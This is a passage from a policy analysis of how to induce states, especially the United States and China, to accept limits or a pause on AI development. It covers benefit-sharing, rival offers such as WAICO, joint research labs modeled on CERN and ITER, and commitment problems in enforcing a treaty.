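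The payment also has to depend on the trailing state staying out of the race. If the leader promised 20 to the loser of a race as well, racing would be worth 30 + 14 − 15 = 29 to the trailing state, because it would still collect the 20 if it lost. Staying out would be worth only 20, even if the leader was certain to pay. An unconditional share therefore wouldn't persuade this state to stop, though it might make the race safer, since a state with less to lose by coming second has less reason to cut corners.

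A designer dealing with a rival should therefore be wary of offering chips or training methods, even though the rival may want these most. Money, market access and finished products such as medicines do less to improve the rival's chances of winning.

### Why governments might refuse

Security services will worry that shared models or computing power could help somebody build a weapon. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the model on their own computers, where they can refuse dangerous requests and limit how far users modify it. They could also share only narrow applications, such as systems that detect disease outbreaks. The United States has set a precedent in space by giving other governments, including China, tracking data that helps prevent satellite collisions. Cyber-defence tools are harder to share safely, because software that finds flaws for owners to repair can also find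 them for attackers.

Recipients may doubt that the profits will exist, or that they will receive any of them. OpenAI originally capped investors' returns, with anything above the cap to go to a non-profit body. By early 2025, it was reportedly planning to drop this arrangement to attract investors. Governments have a poor record too. The United Nations has long asked rich countries to give 0.7 per cent of national income in aid, but in 2023 only five of 31 exceeded the target. Legally binding commitments would help, as would paying part of the benefit at the start.

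A more basic objection is that benefit-sharing could make recipients dependent on the provider. Wiaterek and Snoeij argue that the word "sharing" can disguise this dependence, and that similar arrangements in global health and space have rarely reduced imbalances of power. For example, poorer countries have provided genetic material for medical research but have usually received no share of the resulting products. A country that builds its hospitals or tax system around a foreign AI model would be in serious trouble if the provider withdrew it.

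This objection is difficult to answer because the treaty relies on gains that the giver can withdraw. The threat of withdrawal helps enforce limits, but it also gives the giver power over the recipient. Training local engineers would make a country less dependent, but it would also weaken the threat. A compromise might be to make permanent gifts of things that pose little danger, such as electricity supply, internet connections and basic training, and to attach conditions only to the most advanced services. Recipients would also need a say in any decision to cut them off, as developing countries have on the committee that runs the Montreal Protocol's fund.

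Voters in the giving countries may refuse as well, especially if they are losing jobs to AI. Governments could more easily defend offers that also bring business to domestic companies, such as loans to foreign customers or credits for cloud computing. That argument is less likely to work for payments to a rival. An American president would struggle to explain why the profits of American AI companies should go to China, whatever China had promised in return. Opening markets might be easier to defend, because voters could see what their own country was getting.

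### What existing proposals require in return

Offers of benefits differ in how much they require of recipients. Dennis and colleagues discuss making access conditional on joining international safety efforts, which might involve common standards, monitoring, and sharing information to verify compliance. A state could meet these conditions and still develop more powerful systems.

*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, has three pillars: redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and skills, and preventing dangerous capabilities from spreading. The last two can conflict. Redistributing money does little to spread dangerous capabilities, but transferring technology can, so whoever designs an offer has to decide which technology is safe to transfer.

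Preventing a capability from spreading also doesn't pause its development, because the countries that already have it could go on improving it. States without frontier developers would then be accepting limits while the leading states accepted none. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the nuclear powers at least promised to negotiate on disarmament.

O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024) is named after Atoms for Peace, the American nuclear programme of the 1950s. As Dennis and colleagues summarise it, the United States would propose an agreement that promotes beneficial uses of AI while limiting its dangers. Members would form an alliance and receive its benefits, commit to developing AI safely, and keep high-risk frontier models from non-members.

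The plan suits states without frontier developers, which would gain technology they can't easily build and would give up little. It works only if the members control most of the supply. Otherwise, states can get the technology without accepting the plan's conditions. Under Atoms for Peace, many countries could for years get nuclear technology without accepting full inspections.

The club suits China much less well. Joining would mean accepting rules from an American-led alliance in return for technology that China largely makes for itself. If it stayed out, members would withhold their best technology, as the United States already does with chips. The club would therefore mainly pressure China rather than entice it. Pressure can succeed, as the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions may have shown, but a rival with its own technology can also start its own club.

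None of these proposals involves paying anyone to stop developing AI. Dennis and colleagues, drawing on work by Michel Justen, describe an idea that comes closer, in which states with frontier developers would promise others a share of their financial windfalls, along with useful technologies, so that they don't pursue risky development of their own. A recipient might then gain more by cutting its AI investment and taking the shared benefits than by entering a race it would probably lose. The idea leaves open how much the leaders would pay, how far the recipient would have to cut, and who would verify the cuts.

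It would also need changes before it could support a pause between the leaders. As it stands, only the recipients hold back, and the leaders compensate them with gains from continuing their own development. If the leaders stopped too, there would be less to share, and each would want compensation for stopping. In a hypothetical version for a pause, the two leading states might agree to stop training models above a certain size for two years, and other members might agree not to host such training. In return, those other members would receive a fixed amount of computing time each month, which they would lose if inspectors found a violation. This would give only the other members a reason to sign, so the two leaders would still need one of their own.

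### When somebody else offers more for less

A treaty may also have to compete with offers that don't require countries to accept limits. China began to build such an alternative in July 2025, when Premier Li Qiang proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with its headquarters in Shanghai.

Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026. They included Russia, Brazil, Belarus and Serbia, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*. The Business Times' *Waico* reports that no member of the G7 or the European Union signed. By November there were 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026).

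According to Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, WAICO will help members exchange expertise and technology, run joint research and education projects, and use AI in industry and medicine. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) reports that WAICO's objectives include wider access to AI technologies and services. These promises are broad, and neither description gives an amount of money or computing power, so members may end up with much less than they hope for.

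The official description of the agreement, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026), refers to developing AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction" but doesn't mention caps, inspections, restrictions on dangerous models or any other limits on what members may build. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) wrote before the signing that the organisation would help to "fully unleash the unlimited potential of AI". In October a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that every country has a right to the basic capacity to develop AI independently, according to Xinhua's *Çin, yapay zeka işbirliği örgütüne daha fazla ülke katılımını olumlu karşılayacak*. This position answers the objection about dependence better than an offer of rented access does, but it is nearly the opposite of a treaty that would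 pay countries not to build frontier systems.

The signing rule shows how much a rival offer could matter. In the earlier example of a tolerable pause, a country signs if it thinks the promised benefit of 30 has at least a 33 per cent chance of arriving. Now suppose that WAICO offers the same country something worth 12, with no limits attached. There are three possibilities:

- **The country must choose.** If signing the treaty means giving up WAICO's benefits, the value of not signing rises from 5 to 17. The benefit of the treaty must have at least a 73 per cent chance of arriving.
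- **The benefits overlap.** The country can belong to both, but WAICO already provides 12 of the 30 that the treaty promises, perhaps because both offer similar models. The treaty adds only 18, and the threshold is 56 per cent.
- **The benefits are different.** The country receives WAICO's 12 whether or not it signs, and the treaty adds something else. The threshold stays at 33 per cent.

An American-led club that made countries choose between it and WAICO would therefore harm itself, unless its benefits were much better than China's. It would do better to let members join WAICO too and to offer them things that WAICO doesn't. That may be difficult, because a free model that a country can keep is a strong competitor to a rented one that comes with inspections. TNW reports that at a United Nations meeting in July, China presented its low-cost open-source models as a public good that could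 reduce inequality.

The New Delhi declaration of February 2026 avoids this competition because both rivals support it. The United States and China are among the 88 countries and international organisations backing it, according to Outlook India's *New Delhi Declaration Marks Historic Global Push For Collaborative AI*. The declaration promotes wider access to AI infrastructure, secure and trustworthy systems, and a voluntary Global AI Impact Commons to help countries adopt useful applications. But it is non-binding, and it probably has much of its support because it is easy to endorse. It also creates no defined membership, whereas WAICO has one, along with a founding treaty and a headquarters, and so could in principle reserve benefits for members that accept limits.

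While the United States and China compete for the support of other countries, each has a reason to attach fewer conditions than the other to what it offers. If Washington required inspections in return for computing power, Beijing could offer slightly less computing power without inspections, and vice versa. An offer to states without frontier developers is therefore likely to secure meaningful limits only if the two main suppliers agree on the conditions. If they did, WAICO could be one channel for delivering the benefits.

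## Offering joint research and shared safety results

Chips, money and access to models mostly flow from countries that have them to countries that don't, so they give the two leading AI states little reason to sign a treaty with each other. Joint research might give them a reason, because each side would get something it could neither buy nor make alone. It would also add some of the mutual help that Pruitt's students responded to, in a treaty otherwise based on mutual restraint.

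Governments could offer each other at least three things:

- **A joint laboratory that builds advanced AI.** Each participant would share in the resulting systems and could see what its rival was building there. Smaller countries would get a frontier system that they couldn't afford by themselves.
- **Joint research on safety and verification.** Verification means checking that a country is keeping a promise, such as a promise not to train models above a certain size. A country can invent a checking method alone, but the method is of little use until its rival trusts it too.
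- **An exchange of test results and incident reports.** Each participant would learn about failures inside another country's laboratories, which it might otherwise never hear of.

### What CERN and ITER leave out

People who propose a joint AI laboratory usually have CERN and ITER in mind as models. CERN is the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France.

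Niels Bohr and other leading physicists lobbied their governments to help rebuild European science after the Second World War, and CERN came out of that effort, according to Chatham House. The twelve founding countries pooled their resources because none of them could rival the United States or the Soviet Union alone, according to Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words*. So CERN was a way for allies and neighbours to keep up with two rivals outside it. CERN's *Convention For The Establishment Of A European Organization For Nuclear Research* (1953) rules out work for military purposes and requires the laboratory to make its results generally available. Members pay roughly in proportion to their national income, and they don't have to share information if they think doing so would harm their security.

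ITER is a closer model for a joint American and Chinese laboratory, because its members include rivals. The idea goes back to the 1985 Geneva summit between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev. The members are now the European Union, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. Europe pays 45.6 per cent of the construction costs and the others pay 9.1 per cent each, according to ITER, but every member receives all the scientific results. Equal access may have eased worries about relative gains. Russia was still a member in January 2026, almost four years after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so a joint project can evidently survive very bad relations.

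But ITER stops before the most valuable stage. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (2006) tasks ITER with showing that fusion energy is feasible. Each member expects to build its own prototype power station afterwards. Members contribute nine-tenths of their share as finished components, systems and buildings instead of cash, partly so that their own industries learn how to build the next reactor.

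Both projects therefore cover work that is far from a weapon or a product. A similar stopping point is hard to find in AI, because a laboratory that showed a powerful model was feasible would already have the model, and its staff would know how to make another. ITER trains each member to continue alone, and doing the same would be a serious flaw in an AI laboratory meant to end a race.

Cost is another difference. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that CERN, ITER and the International Space Station have fixed costs that universities and even some countries cannot afford. High costs are a good reason for Canada or Italy to join an AI laboratory, but a much weaker one for the United States, where companies already pay for frontier development, or for China, which has its own industry. The leaders would also have to accept delay. Bucknall, Siddiqui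 and colleagues (2025) note in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that ITER is nine years behind schedule and that private companies may overtake it. Delay might be welcome during a pause, but only if nobody outside the laboratory could overtake it.

### Would a joint laboratory replace national programmes?

The phrase "CERN for AI" covers so many plans that it is barely useful. In the discussion of *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a reply drafted with an AI system reports that the Simon Institute found 14 proposals and three existing projects using the label. Some would build frontier models, while others would test models for safety, counterbalance the big companies or secure computing power for Europe. The most important choice for a treaty, which Brundage names in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, is whether the project consolidates AI development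 or complements what already exists.

CERN and ITER complement national programmes. Under its convention, CERN is meant to avoid duplicating research in its members' laboratories, and under its agreement, ITER is meant to promote cooperation among national fusion programmes, which continue. The European plans for AI follow this pattern. CFG's *Building CERN for AI* proposes starting with countries in the European Economic Area and trusted partners such as the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada, with tiers of membership to protect sensitive technology. The European Commission has announced its own "CERN for AI". Switzerland may be partly excluded from it because it isn't in the EU, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe's 'CERN for AI'*. These plans don't bring the United States and China together, though they may be good for European science.

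Other proposals would replace national programmes. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) describes a single facility that would carry out all frontier training and share its models with other countries under an international agency's supervision. Only countries that made verifiable commitments to safe practices could accumulate large amounts of computing power. A treaty needs gains like this, which can be withheld from countries that don't commit, although the threat of losing chips makes this one partly a penalty.

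Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* also proposes a monopoly on developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs about as well as the most capable people at nearly all mental work. The author thinks most of the benefit would come from giving one international project sole control, which would also make it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. A small group of democracies would found the project, and the United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes. China would not be a founder, so to Beijing the project would look much like existing American-led clubs.

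Forethought takes its model from Intelsat, an international organisation that owned and ran communications satellites from the 1960s. Unlike CERN, Intelsat shows that governments can share a technology with commercial and strategic value. Its history gives less reason to think that a shared project can keep a monopoly. The Soviet Union stayed out and led the creation of a rival system, Intersputnik, in 1971. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* describes how Intelsat also had to compete with domestic satellites in the 1970s, regional systems in the 1980s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

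A laboratory that merely complemented national programmes would be an odd offer during a pause, because the leading states would be founding a new frontier developer after agreeing to stop frontier development. If they exempted the laboratory and later resumed their own programmes, each would take home what its researchers had learned. Each would also be tempted to send its second-best people and keep its best ideas for itself. Even CERN's members found cooperation harder when national plans were at stake. In the late 1950s, a CERN study group on fusion got scientists exchanging reports but didn't produce a joint European research programme, and Britain set up its own fusion laboratory at Culham.

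A laboratory that replaced national programmes would fit a pause better. It could release some of the medicines and discoveries that the pause was holding back, and both governments could watch the work. But neither would close its own programme unless it was sure the other had done the same. They would need the inspections and limits that make a treaty hard to negotiate, so offering the laboratory can't get them past that difficulty. It could be a reward once the inspections work.

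Some developers like the idea of collaborating. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if all the other big AI companies joined. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reports that he answered "I think so" and added that he had always dreamed of scientific collaboration as AGI approached. Governments are less open to it. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that President Trump has made clear he doesn't want the United States to share its technological lead with China.

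### Which safety research could rivals share?

A joint institution could do safety research without building frontier models. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) distinguishes a body that would develop advanced AI from an "AI Safety Project", which would study how to make AI systems reliable and harder to misuse. The project would have plenty of its own engineers and computing power, and would get access to models through agreements with the companies that made them.

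Bucknall and colleagues ask which parts of such research rivals could safely do together. They look for four dangers. Cooperation might advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere, or help a rival catch up. It might expose other secrets, such as weaknesses in a country's electricity grid. It might also give a hostile participant a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software. They then apply these tests to four areas of research:

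| Area | Why it may be safe to share | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification methods | They check claims that both sides already know about, such as how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors learn about hardware or security, or a participant builds in a way to cheat |
| Protocols and standards | They write down what everyone already knows | A country shapes the standard to suit its own companies |
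| Shared infrastructure | Software for running tests reveals little | Shared computing power can train dangerous models |
| Evaluations of models | Tests for false or biased answers reveal little | Tests of dangerous abilities reveal secrets or help a rival improve its models |

Bucknall and colleagues judge that verification and protocols are the less difficult areas, though they don't think rivals should avoid the other two. Some of the dangers also have remedies. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries may fly over one another's territory only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. An AI inspection could similarly be limited to measuring one agreed quantity. To guard against backdoors, the participants could develop verification software in public and pay outsiders to find its flaws.

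This ranking covers only risks. Bucknall and colleagues explicitly leave the benefits for later work, but benefits matter just as much to someone designing an offer. Much of what makes an area safe also makes it less attractive. For example, a protocol that codifies what both countries already know can't leak much, but it also teaches them little.

Verification is the exception, because its value depends on both sides trusting the same method. Early cooperation can also ensure that the method works with each country's equipment. Joint work on verification would affect a different part of the signing rule, by making the rest of a treaty more believable. In the earlier example of a tolerable pause, a party that saw a 50 per cent chance of its rival complying needed a 50 per cent chance that the promised benefit would arrive. If a jointly tested inspection method raised its confidence in its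 rival to 80 per cent, a 40 per cent chance of the benefit would be enough.

A verification method is worth very little on its own, though, because a government that doesn't want limits on AI has no use for a better way to check them.

### Testing together and reporting accidents

Researchers widely agree on what safety work is needed. More than 100 people from 11 countries met in April 2025 and produced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). More than 100 people from 13 countries took part in the next meeting, in May 2026, which produced *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026). Its contributors include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei.

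Bengio and colleagues call some safety work an "area of mutual interest", meaning that competitors can share it with little risk to themselves. They compare it to aviation safety, where Boeing and Airbus share information even though they compete to sell aircraft. For AI they suggest common thresholds for unacceptable risk, shared reporting of incidents, and devices that let a company or a state prove it is keeping a commitment without exposing its secrets. They also include risk evaluations and cite Bucknall and colleagues in support, although Bucknall and colleagues rank evaluations among the harder areas. Both can be right, because a test of whether a model invents facts is easier to share than a test of whether it can attack a power station.

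Joint testing has mostly involved friendly governments. In December 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes published the results of a joint pre-release test of OpenAI's o1 model. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has also run joint exercises, including one on AI agents in 2025, but China was not among the network's founding members. These tests show that governments can agree on methods and compare results, but not that a government would give a rival's experts access to its best models.

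There may also be no obvious partner in China for this work. China's counterpart to the safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network of existing Chinese organisations. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that in June 2025 the network mainly represented China in international discussions and did not appear designed to test frontier models itself. Some of its members might be able to do the testing, but an American institute would first need to know who had the authority to share the results.

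In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two governments would discuss ways to warn each other of AI safety problems and share methods of testing advanced systems, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Those methods could range from harmless software to some of the most sensitive research in the field.

Incident reports are easier to share than test methods, and because serious failures are rare, sharing them gives each country more cases to learn from than it has on its own. But the countries need a common definition of an incident, and each government has to make its own companies report before it can share anything. A useful report also includes which safeguards failed, and a rival might be able to exploit that information. The participants will probably report embarrassing accidents late or leave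 out the details, so each should expect to receive somewhat less than the agreement requires.

Another reason not to expect too much from new research is that, according to Bengio and colleagues, developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods if they'd had stronger reasons to use them. If so, a government could reduce much of its risk without a treaty by making its own companies follow known good practice.

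### Why each side would rather the other paid

Safety research is awkward to offer as an inducement because once somebody publishes a result, everybody can use it, including those who paid nothing. Economists call such a result a public good.

In an invented example, a safety result costs 6 to produce and is worth 10 to each of two countries. If one country does the work alone and publishes it, that country nets 4 and the other gets 10. If they split the cost, each nets 7. If neither does the work, each gets 0. The table compares what one country gets from each choice here with what it would get under a rule that only participants may see the result.

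| Who sees the result | This country's choice | If the other takes part | If the other doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Take part | 7 | 4 |
| Everyone | Stay out | 10 | 0 |
| Participants only | Take part | 7 | 4 |
| Participants only | Stay out | 0 | 0 |

When everyone sees the result, each country would like the other to pay, since 10 is better than 7. But it would rather pay alone than have no result, since 4 is better than 0. This is the game of chicken again, with each side waiting for the other to give way. The research probably gets done, though perhaps late. A country that expects its rival to do the work has no reason to accept limits on its AI programme in return for a share in the research, because its status quo value is already 10 and it would get only 7 by taking part.

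Under the participants-only rule, taking part is better whatever the other country does. It gives 7 instead of 0 if the other takes part, and 4 instead of 0 if it doesn't.

That overstates the offer's value, however, because a country that stays out can do the research itself. It then nets 4, so joining the project gains it only 3, the half of the cost it no longer pays. Two rich countries are unlikely to accept painful limits on their AI programmes to save half the cost of research they could each afford.

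The incentives change if the research is too expensive for either side alone. Suppose it costs 12 and is still worth 10 to each. A country that did it alone would lose 2, so neither would. If they split the cost, each gains 4. Even if they publish everything, neither has much reason to stop paying, because the other would then abandon the project and neither would get the result. This works only if each can see whether the other is still contributing. Published research can therefore attract the leading states, as long as neither would finish it alone.

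This narrows the list considerably. Most current safety research costs far less than training a frontier model, so Washington and Beijing can usually each afford it alone. Better candidates are verification methods that both must trust and studies that need data from both countries' accidents. Very large safety experiments might also qualify if they needed more computing power than either government would set aside.

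### The cost of shutting outsiders out

Sharing results only with participants makes joining more attractive, but it can make everybody less safe because AI accidents and misuse cross borders. If a treaty's members know how to stop a model from escaping its test environment but don't tell an outsider how, the outsider's models remain more likely to escape and attack the members' computers.

In the cheaper example, suppose one country produces the result, its rival refuses to join, and the rival's ignorance of the result exposes the first country to an expected harm of 5. The first country still nets 4 if it publishes the result, but nets 4 − 5 = −1 if it withholds it. Withholding therefore hurts the first country as well as the rival. A rival that understands this can refuse to join and wait to receive the result without contributing.

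So the threat to withhold results is least believable for the safety results that matter most. In the early 1960s, the United States shared the basic designs of Permissive Action Links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon, with the Soviet Union. According to Bucknall and colleagues, it did so because both countries gained from preventing an accidental escalation and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. Because sharing the designs was already in its interest, the United States couldn't use them to win a concession. A government that minds its rival's gains enough might still withhold such a result, which would put both countries in more danger.

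The parties to a treaty could publish whatever prevents serious accidents and reserve other benefits for members. CERN makes its results available to everyone, yet countries pay to belong. Members vote on the budget and the research programme, and a member that falls more than two years behind with its payments loses its vote. A country that joins late has to contribute to past construction costs, which makes waiting less rewarding. ITER's members contribute mostly equipment made by their own industries, so much of their spending supports jobs at home.

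An AI safety institute could reserve similar benefits for its members, such as posts for researchers, computing time and a vote on what to study next. Countries that didn't join wouldn't become more dangerous without them. These benefits might persuade a country with few AI researchers and little computing power to join, but the United States and China would value them much less.

### When safety work improves the product

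Safety research can also make AI systems more capable. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. Developers use it to make models behave better, but it also improves the models' performance. The same is true of testing, because testers look for ways to bring out a model's full abilities. One early method was to tell the model to "think step by step", which made it much better at many tasks. Some developers have since built the instruction into their products.

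Leakage from joint research could do two kinds of damage during a pause. If the research improved everybody's models equally, neither side would fall behind, but the project would continue the progress that the pause was meant to stop. If it helped one side more, that side would be more likely to win a race if the pause ended. The leading state would be especially worried about this, since it has more to give away. Its fear isn't always justified, because knowledge can flow both ways. Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing in 1998, and in 2015 a team there introduced deep residual networks, a design that advanced AI research around the world.

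The risk of leakage makes it harder for joint research to be both safe and attractive. A trailing country may want to take part in joint testing mainly to learn how the leader's models work. If the organisers remove everything it could learn from, the leader will be more willing to agree, but the trailing country will have less reason to. Joint work on verification methods has less of this problem, since both countries can benefit from knowing that a data centre is following the rules without learning how to run it better.

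The organisers could also separate the people who need access to secrets from those who don't. Scientists from both countries could design a test in public and let each government run it on its own models. The governments would then share only whether a model had passed an agreed threshold. This would protect the models and the methods for drawing out their abilities. But each side would have to trust the other's report unless they also found a way to verify it.

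### Does joint work build trust or replace a treaty?

The best precedent for trust is the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Their governments had signed a treaty in 1974 limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons, but it had not entered into force, largely because they disagreed about how to check compliance. The experiment let both sides try the measuring methods on real explosions. They agreed on new verification terms in 1990, and the treaty entered into force that December. Bucknall and colleagues credit the experiment with helping to advance arms control.

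Relations between Washington and Moscow were improving quickly in those years, which would have helped even without the experiment. But the joint work addressed the specific issue holding up the treaty. In Antarctica, too, the governments had tried out the arrangement before their treaty made it permanent.

General scientific collaboration has a weaker record of bringing about agreements. American and Chinese scientists collaborate on AI research more than those of any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook the United Kingdom in 2017 as American researchers' main foreign partner, according to Bucknall and colleagues, though most American safety papers have no foreign author. The two governments cooperated much less. Their scientists could already work together without a treaty, so the governments didn't have to negotiate one to get the benefit.

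Joint research could even make a treaty less likely. A government under pressure to act on AI can point to a shared institute and a yearly conference, which are far easier for it to accept than limits on its own companies. Combined with a pause that has already calmed people down, a research programme could help produce a comfortable stalemate, in which scientists do useful work and their governments feel less need to decide anything.

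A joint project is less likely to replace a treaty if the treaty depends on its result. The United States and China could, for example, develop a way to measure how much computing power a training run had used and try it at one data centre in each country. If they set the trial for a date before the pause was due to end, both governments would know, while they still had time to negotiate a limit, whether they could verify it. Each would also find out whether the other was willing to admit inspectors.

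## Making the offer hold, and in what order to make it

A tested inspection method lets two governments check a promise, but it doesn't give either of them a reason to keep it. In the signing rule, a single number, d, represented a party's doubts about whether the benefit would arrive. Much of that doubt comes from what political scientists call the commitment problem. Two governments may know of terms they both prefer to no agreement but be unable to sign them, because each can see that the other will later have a reason to break them.

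### Why a good bargain can be impossible to promise

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) illustrates the problem with two gunslingers. Both would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. But each would most like to shoot the other in the back, and with no sheriff in town, neither can credibly promise not to. Better communication wouldn't help, because they already understand each other perfectly.

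A treaty that pays for limits on AI could fail in this way because of the payer, the recipient or the payment.

The payer may stop paying. Once a country has shut down its largest training runs and its best engineers have left, it can't easily restart, so the payer risks less by cutting it off. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) describes a similar pattern before wars. A temporarily weak state promises its rival a series of concessions, then stops making them once it is strong enough. The rival expects this, so it has little trust in the later promises.

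The recipient may take the money and break the limits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests this is because a more capable system mainly benefits its developers, while everybody bears the risk of a catastrophe.

The payment itself may shift power toward the side that receives it. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin apparently thought he needed to defend Leningrad. Finland refused, largely because it expected him to use the islands to press for more. This led to a war that Fearon thinks both governments wanted to avoid. Advanced chips could create the same problem if they were offered as payment in an AI treaty.

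Powell argues that large, rapid shifts of power cause all of these commitment problems. Small transfers of territory need not cause trouble if each changes the military odds only slightly, but a transfer is dangerous if it includes a mountain pass or river crossing that changes the odds sharply. For AI, the equivalent would be the delivery that gives a country enough chips to train a dangerous model. Splitting a large transfer into small ones helps only if the total stays below that amount.

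Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that dangerous capabilities may come to require less computing power, which would allow more actors to violate an agreement. They call the threshold at which a policy stops working the "enforcement breaking point". Chips that were too weak for a violation when they were delivered could therefore be enough for one a few years later.

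### When it pays to comply

Suppose a country receives a payment of 6 in every period in which it keeps to the limits (the numbers are invented). It could instead break out (train a forbidden system) and gain 40 once, but the other members would notice before the next payment and never pay again. The country already has the current payment, so it compares 40 with the value of all the payments still to come.

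That value depends on the discount factor, δ, which is what a unit received next period is worth today. The future payments are worth 6δ + 6δ² + 6δ³ + …, or 6δ/(1 − δ). If δ is 0.9, they are worth 54, and the country does better by complying. If δ is 0.8, they are worth 24, and it does better by breaking out. The two options are equally good when δ is 40/46, or about 0.87.

A lump sum paid at signing does not deter a country from breaking out later. If the payer hands over all 54 on the first day, the country can keep it and break out for another 40. Paying 540 would not help unless the payer could get the money back.

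Payment in chips can gradually undo the deterrent. If each delivery also adds 2 to the value of breaking out, that value reaches 56 after eight deliveries, while the future payments are still worth 54. A payer that foresees this won't make the first delivery.

The example leaves out what happens after the treaty collapses. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) includes this in its model of a similar choice facing two states. In the model, agreements are easier to enforce when states care more about the future, detect cheating faster, have less to gain from it, and would be worse off without cooperation. Fear of returning to a frightening race would therefore help hold the treaty together. If a collapse would only bring back a comfortable pause, states would have little reason to comply beyond the treaty's benefits, so the pause weakens the reason to comply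 as well as the reason to sign.

Fearon also finds that lopsided agreements between equally powerful states are harder to enforce, because the side with the worse terms is more tempted to leave. So a government that hurriedly accepts the smaller share may be tempted to leave later.

### What an expected ending does

Expecting a pause to end early has the same effect as a lower discount factor. Suppose δ is 0.9, but the country sees a 10 per cent chance in each period that the pause will collapse, ending the payments. A payment due next period is then worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of its face value. The value of the future payments falls from 54 to about 26, and breaking out becomes the better choice, even though the amounts set in the treaty have not changed.

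A fixed end date has a similar effect. With δ at 0.9 and no other risk, the remaining payments outweigh 40 only if there are at least 13 of them. Each side also knows that the other will be tempted near the end, which gives it a reason to cheat first. Fearon attaches little importance to this incentive, since small changes to the model, such as uncertainty about which period is the last, can remove it. Breaking out should also be worth less as the end approaches, because cheating a month before the limits expire gains only a month's head start.

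Still, a designer would be wise to let some of the benefits outlast the limits. If five payments remain, they are worth about 22. A final payment of 31, paid with the fifth and only to a country with a clean record, would raise the total value to just over 40.

A designer probably needs both a pause that expires soon, so that governments don't become too comfortable with it, and treaty benefits that last long after signature. These are compatible because the pause and the treaty can last for different lengths of time. In Fearon's model, states take longer to agree when they expect to live with the terms for a long time, because even a slightly better deal is then worth holding out for. They settle sooner when delay does them more harm. A pause that will soon expire makes delay more harmful, and long-lasting benefits give states a reason to comply once they have signed.

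### Tools for keeping both sides to the bargain

**Payment in stages** needs milestones that both sides can measure, and a payer that delivers on time. Under the Agreed Framework of 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The oil often came late, and construction of the reactors fell years behind. In 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and the oil shipments stopped. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, and in 2006 it tested a bomb. The freeze lasted about eight years, a real achievement, but each government could accuse the other of breaking the deal first.

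**Conditional access** means the recipient keeps a service only while it complies. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) compares this with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which violators can lose access to peaceful nuclear technology. For AI, it suggests chips that need a licence to run, which an authority could revoke, or chips that switch themselves off when they exceed a cap on computation. Conditional access works only if the giver can cut off the service quickly and the recipient can't replace it. It fails if the recipient has stockpiled chips or built a substitute, or if the giver hesitates because hospitals depend on the service. It also fails if the giver cuts off access to win an unrelated trade dispute, so the treaty should list the permitted grounds for doing so.

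**Third-party custody** protects the recipient from a payer that changes its mind. In January 1981, to free the American hostages in Iran, the United States moved nearly $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an escrow account at the Bank of England. Algeria, the mediator, authorised the release of the money once the hostages had left. Custody suits money and shares better than chips, which become outdated in storage. It needs a custodian that both sides trust and a release rule that neither can block. The 1981 rule was simple because everybody could see whether the hostages had left. No single event would prove compliance with an AI treaty, so a custodian would have to judge a long series of inspection reports, and either government might accuse it of bias.

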